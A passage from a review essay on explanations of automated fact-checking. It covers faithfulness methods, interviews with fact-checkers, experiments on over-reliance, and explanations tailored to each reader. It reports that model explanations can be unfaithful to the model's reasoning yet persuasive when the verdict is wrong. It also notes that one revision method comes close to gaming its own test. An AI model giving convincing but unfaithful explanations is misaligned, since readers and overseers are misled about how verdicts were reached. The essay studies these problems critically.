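The researchers conclude that people preferred CLUE about twice as often as the baseline. But CLUE had two entries in each comparison and the baseline had one, so CLUE would win about two thirds of the time even if all three were equally good. It won 67.8 per cent of the time for overall quality, which is almost exactly chance. Its results for helpfulness and non-redundancy are slightly above chance, and the average ranks also slightly favour it. Since the participants rarely agreed with one another, these results are weak evidence that CLUE's explanations are better, and the automatic test supports CLUE more strongly.

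### Attempts to make explanations more faithful

CLUE guides an explanation before the model writes it, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) has the model revise its explanation afterwards. The model answers a question and explains its answer, then receives feedback and rewrites the explanation up to three times. The feedback is either the model's own critique or a list of the five input words that seem to have mattered most to the answer.

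They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ComVE, e-SNLI and ECQA, another set of commonsense questions. The table gives the average share of explanations that failed the counterfactual test, counting only cases where an inserted word changed the answer.

| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 attempts | 49.7% |
| Revised after the model's own critique | 47.6% |
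| Revised with words the model listed | 37.2% |
| Revised with words chosen by Integrated Gradients | 36.3% |
| Revised with words chosen by attention | 36.0% |

The word lists clearly worked better than open-ended criticism, and models could produce lists themselves that were nearly as good as those from the other methods. But the method comes close to teaching to the test, because if the inserted word is on the list, the model is told to use the word the test looks for. It could add the word without describing its role correctly.

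Length may also account for some of the improvement, since the explanations grew with each revision and a longer text is more likely to include the word. But length can't explain all of the improvement, because free-text critiques lengthened explanations more than the word lists did and reduced failures less.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training for one measure of faithfulness improves others. For each question, they sampled several versions of the reasoning a model writes before its answer and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring version or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

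Four of their measures test whether altering the written reasoning changes the answer, as do the tests that Parcalabescu and Frank compared. Another method changes the model instead, making it unlearn the knowledge expressed in one step of its reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after losing a fact, the step that stated the fact may not have mattered.

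Training on the text-based measures improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the unlearning score improved text-based measures in 47 of 55. But training on one text-based measure improved another in only 96 of 144. Some text-based measures conflicted, since training models to react to mistakes in their reasoning lowered their paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons.

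The link with unlearning is some of the best support for the defenders' side of the self-consistency dispute. If the text-based tests measured only surface agreement, it would be unclear why training on them affects results on a test that alters the model's parameters. But the average gains were small, and the experiments covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and logic. Sun also cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text changed the unlearning test's scores substantially, so some of the effect may come from damage to the model rather than the loss of a particular fact. Neither kind of test can examine steps that a model doesn't write down.

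Measures of explanations written after the answer also give conflicting results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) compared two of these measures on four language models and six datasets, none of which were about fact-checking. One was the faithfulness score from LExT, the framework for medical explanations. The other rewrites an explanation to support a different answer, gives it back to the model and checks whether the model changes its answer to match.

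The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. This figure overstates their disagreement, because the researchers counted only the top quarter of LExT scores as faithful. If the other measure labeled three quarters of the explanations faithful, the two would conflict on half of them even with identical rankings.

Using the measures to choose explained examples for a prompt gave a more informative result. On mathematics problems, examples that scored well on LExT lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with a random choice, while examples chosen by the other measure lowered it by about 41 points. For Llama-3.3-70B, both choices raised accuracy by at least 35 points. The Mistral results show that the two measures can select very different explanations, although accuracy is not itself evidence of faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues recommend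 reporting such disagreement between measures as uncertainty in the measurement.

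## What explanations do for readers and professional fact-checkers

A fact-checker who uses an automated system must decide whether to publish its verdict, and a reader must decide whether to believe it. A written explanation may help with either decision even if it does not reflect how the model reached the verdict. Sun calls this helpfulness "utility" and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Researchers have studied utility by interviewing professional fact-checkers and by measuring how often other people accept a system's wrong answers.

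### What fact-checkers ask for

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for about an hour each. The sample is small and the interviews were all in English, but the last two interviews produced no new themes.

The ten fact-checkers said they look first for primary sources, such as court documents, official statements and original datasets. One avoids citing news reports because "media will provide interpretation". Another checks whether a dataset covers the right period, whether anyone has criticised its methods, and how heavily processed it already is. If the available sources don't settle a question, they contact officials or academics, as Sherman did when she asked the Treasury about cancelled mortgage trials. Automated systems mostly rely on secondary sources such as Wikipedia and news articles. They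 also tend to judge each document separately, whereas fact-checkers compare sources.

Because of these habits, the participants wanted an explanation to point to the specific passage or video frame that supports the verdict, so that they could check it themselves. They also wanted it to list the sources the system searched, the search terms it used and why it selected the evidence it did. One participant had used a tool whose makers explained it in a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow. She wanted the steps in terms a journalist would use, such as which tweets the tool had searched and which keywords had narrowed them down. Seven participants also wanted to know what data a system was trained on, partly because many tools work badly outside English or with African accents.

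Confidence scores did not give the fact-checkers the information they needed about uncertainty. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers. Warren and colleagues add that a system should identify missing information so that a fact-checker can ask for it.

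The interviews give some support to the eight properties that Kotonya and Toni took from the research literature, especially context and impartiality. Parsimony is more doubtful, because the fact-checkers interviewed would accept a longer explanation if the extra detail let them repeat the check.

Nine of the ten fact-checkers raised replicability, but only three or four discussed whether an explanation should be faithful to the model. Three wanted an explanation they could easily pass on to readers, even if it did not show what happened inside the tool. A fourth worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

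Professional fact-checkers insist on showing their work, but their articles don't record how they reached their verdicts, which may explain why they would accept an unfaithful automated explanation. One fact-checker said that research can be chaotic while the article has to proceed step by step, and some traced their first suspicion of a claim to instinct. Readers trust the articles because they can follow the sources to the same conclusion. They could trust an automated explanation for the same reason, provided that someone follows the sources.

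### Three experiments on over-reliance

Most readers will not repeat a fact-check, so it matters how reading the explanation affects them. Three experiments measured over-reliance, or following a system when it is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages retrieved by a search. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and source links on general-knowledge questions instead of claims. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied the type of explanation, the model's certainty and whether its verdict was correct. The first two teams are not the ones that developed FaithLens and the debate method, despite the shared surnames.

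| | Si and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 308 | 208 |
| Items per person | 20 claims | 8 questions | 8 claims |
| Decision | True or false | One of two answers | Use the AI's verdict or do more research |
| AI correct | 78% | 50% | 50% |
| Evidence | Ten Wikipedia passages, for some groups | Three links, on half the questions | Two documents, always available |
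| Explanations | For some groups | On half the questions | For two of three groups |

The claims used by Si and colleagues came from a dataset whose writers had tried to mislead people. With only the claim to go on, participants were right 59 per cent of the time. Passages raised this to 73 per cent and explanations to 74 per cent, and explanations took one minute per claim where passages took two and a half. But the averages hide a large difference between the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly and those it had not:

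| Shown with the claim | Participants right when ChatGPT was right | Participants right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted passages.

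Giving people one explanation for each side reduced this problem, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT's single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but some participants believed the supporting explanation, which only repeated that he was third.

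On these figures, readers judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages when the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right 78 per cent of the time, close enough to that threshold to explain the near tie. Explanations would have a clearer advantage with a more accurate model, unless its remaining errors were also more convincing.

Kim and colleagues told participants that the answers came from an AI system called Theta, which did not exist. They measured how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

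| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks strange because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more likely. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

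Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but opened none. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. With contradictory explanations, 70 per cent of people agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent.

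In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who read explanations of the verdict used the system's wrong verdicts 39.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 32.1 per cent for those who read explanations of the model's uncertainty, generated with CLUE, and 35.5 per cent for those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score. These differences were not statistically significant, so the researchers found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance.

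Participants also read far more of the evidence than Theta's users did. 64 per cent of them opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three people never opened any. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, because 83 per cent of the group without explanations opened everything, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the two groups that had them.

### Why the results differ

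The comparisons are not the same. Everyone in the 2026 experiment could read the evidence, so it tested what an explanation adds to evidence. The earlier experiments include similar comparisons, which are less favourable to explanations than the 2026 result:

| Experiment | Wrong answers followed with evidence only | With evidence and an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 46% | 57% |
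| Kim and colleagues | 68% | 77% |
| Warren and colleagues | 36% | 32% (uncertainty) or 39% (verdict) |

The first row needs some caution because it compares groups of only 16 people. The group with passages alone also never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so its 46 per cent made the same mistake independently. Still, having evidence does not seem enough to cancel the effect of a wrong explanation.

Evidence may have more effect when it is easy to use. Theta's links led to outside websites, and the ten Wikipedia passages totaled nearly 1,900 words per claim. In the 2026 experiment, two documents appeared beside the verdict, and people could open each with one click. In a pilot, people often focused on these documents and ignored the system's verdict and explanation.

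Because of that pilot, Warren and colleagues stopped asking people whether the claim was true or false. They asked instead whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. Someone who can't tell whether the system is right can safely choose more research, and offering that option also suggests that the system may be wrong. In the other two experiments, people had to pick an answer, so someone guessing at random would follow a wrong prediction half the time. The lower percentages in the last row of the table may therefore reflect the options people had as much as better judgement. The options don't explain why the explanations made so little difference, since all three groups had the same ones.

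Chance could explain part of it. The group with verdict explanations used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than the group without explanations, almost the same as the rise from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent for Theta. Each group made only 276 decisions about wrong verdicts, so the data are also compatible with a true increase of ten points. The experiment is better evidence against a very large effect, like the one ChatGPT's explanations had on people without passages, than against a modest one.

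Warren and colleagues suggest another reason, that their explanations made mistakes easier to notice by referring to specific parts of the evidence. This is plausible, and some participants reported noticing mistakes that way. But when Si and colleagues showed participants passages along with an explanation that cited them, participants still judged only 43 per cent of the claims correctly when the explanation was wrong.

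Professionals assess evidence differently. Participants in the 2026 experiment were not given the names of the sources and were told to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Some tried to guess the sources anyway, and took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality, whereas a fact-checker would have asked who had collected them.

### What the experiments show about faithfulness

No experiment measured whether the explanations reflected a model's decision, and Theta made no decisions. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, using the same wording for right and wrong answers, and presented the replies as Theta's. These explanations still made people more likely to agree with the answers. An explanation can therefore persuade people even when it is unrelated to how the answer was reached.

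In the 2026 experiment, the researchers edited the generated explanations to make their length and structure consistent, and sometimes added a missing link between the evidence and the certainty score. These edits make the groups easier to compare, but the edited text cannot be used to test whether CLUE's explanations are faithful.

One of these explanations shows that a text can become harder to use when it follows the model more closely. The claim was that a windmill could turn until it falls apart without generating the energy used to build it, and the system labelled it false with 31 per cent certainty. The verdict explanation said that a windmill on a good site could repay that energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation said that the phrase "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, which reduced the certainty. This may describe something that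 affected the model, but a reader learns almost nothing about windmills from it. Readers could also easily mistake the 31 per cent for the probability of the verdict, which can't be below 33 per cent for the most probable of three labels. The figure is calculated from the entropy of the model's probabilities for all three.

Participants detected some bad explanations. When those without passages correctly overruled a wrong explanation from ChatGPT, they relied on a contradiction in its text about 41 per cent of the time. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. Participants who also had the passages mostly relied on those to correct ChatGPT.

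A contradiction between reasons and verdict also suggests that the reasons did not produce the verdict. If a faithful explanation has to be self-consistent, as Parcalabescu and Frank hold, readers can catch some unfaithful explanations by noticing contradictions. But if a system ignored the evidence and still produced an accurate summary of Mariano's article, readers would find nothing wrong with the summary. No participant in these experiments had to recognise such a case, so the results are not evidence that readers could.

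Many people seem to assume that explanations are faithful. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took at least some of its responses as roughly faithful accounts of how it had reached the answer, often because the response listed steps or sources. A few with more technical knowledge disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". In the 2026 experiment, one participant wrote that the explanations helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic". These errors were in the text of the explanations, and the experiment could not show whether the model had made the same ones in reaching its verdict.

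Researchers could build on the counterfactual test to check directly whether readers can recognize a faithful explanation. They would show readers some explanations that mention the word that changed a verdict and others that omit it, then ask them to predict how the model would judge the claim without that word. If readers were equally confident in their predictions with both kinds of explanation, they could not tell which was faithful.

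### Different explanations for different readers

Fact-checkers told Warren and colleagues that they can't know what their readers already understand, so they assume very little knowledge and include as much detail as possible. A language model could instead write a separate version for each reader. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to do this. It receives a claim, its verdict, the evidence, an existing explanation and a reader profile, then rewrites the explanation. The profile covers age, gender, education, news habits, and how much the reader prefers deliberation to intuition.

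A larger language model played each reader and chose between explanations, and the small model learned from those choices. No real readers took part. In the final test, on 271 claims with ten reader profiles each, three language models acted as judges. They preferred the rewritten version to the original in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the judge, and by majority vote found 96 per cent of the rewrites faithful to the evidence. The judges also compared versions written for the given profile with versions written for another profile picked at random. When they had a consistent preference, they chose the matching version about three quarters of the time. These results show that the system adapts its output, but only to reader preferences simulated by a language model.

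The faithfulness check uses another language model as an auditor. Under its instructions, explanations "may use different sufficient subsets of evidence" and need not mention every source. An explanation fails if it lacks essential support, overstates the evidence or changes the meaning of the verdict. The check tests sufficiency, as Glockner and colleagues did for single sentences, and is weaker than a test of coverage.

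Sometimes the difference is harmless, as with the two sentences that each confirm Joan Crawford's four marriages. But for Johnson's oil-spill claim, an explanation that gave only the two blowouts of 1970 could pass the audit, and so could one that gave only the scientists' remarks. Either would be sufficient for the verdict but incomplete. A reader who saw only the blowouts, and doubted that they were "major", would not learn that there was a second objection to the claim.

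Wen and colleagues' example explanations vary more in detail than in their choice of evidence. For the false claim that the Earth has more than enough plant life to deal with carbon dioxide, a reader with a strong preference for deliberation gets two paragraphs, which mention that the evidence does not quantify how much plants and oceans can absorb. A reader who prefers intuition gets the verdict and one sentence, without that qualification. Every version has to keep necessary qualifications, so the short one is acceptable only if this qualification is unnecessary.

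Another example is a photograph of a zebra born with spots. The longest version names the two scientists who explained the animal's condition and the magazine that one of them spoke to. The shortest version states the condition as fact, without a source. That would not satisfy the fact-checkers who wanted readers to be able to trace every step, and this version goes to a reader whose profile suggests they are unlikely to examine opposing evidence.

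Mixed verdicts would be a harder test, because an explanation of why a claim is half-true has to include the evidence on both sides. For the claim about Gwen Moore's missed votes, every reader would need to see both her unusually bad quarter and her poor record over the whole session. Wen and colleagues avoided such cases by keeping only claims that they could label as supported or refuted.

The training also rewards persuasion, because the simulated readers were told to choose the explanation that would best help them "understand and accept" the conclusion. The verdicts came from existing fact-checking datasets, so most were probably right. But if an automated system supplied a wrong verdict, the same rewriting could make it more convincing to each reader, and Si and colleagues found that people already follow wrong explanations too readily. One safeguard would be to require every version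 to contain the same points and sources, and let the reader's profile affect only the wording, the order and any additional detail.
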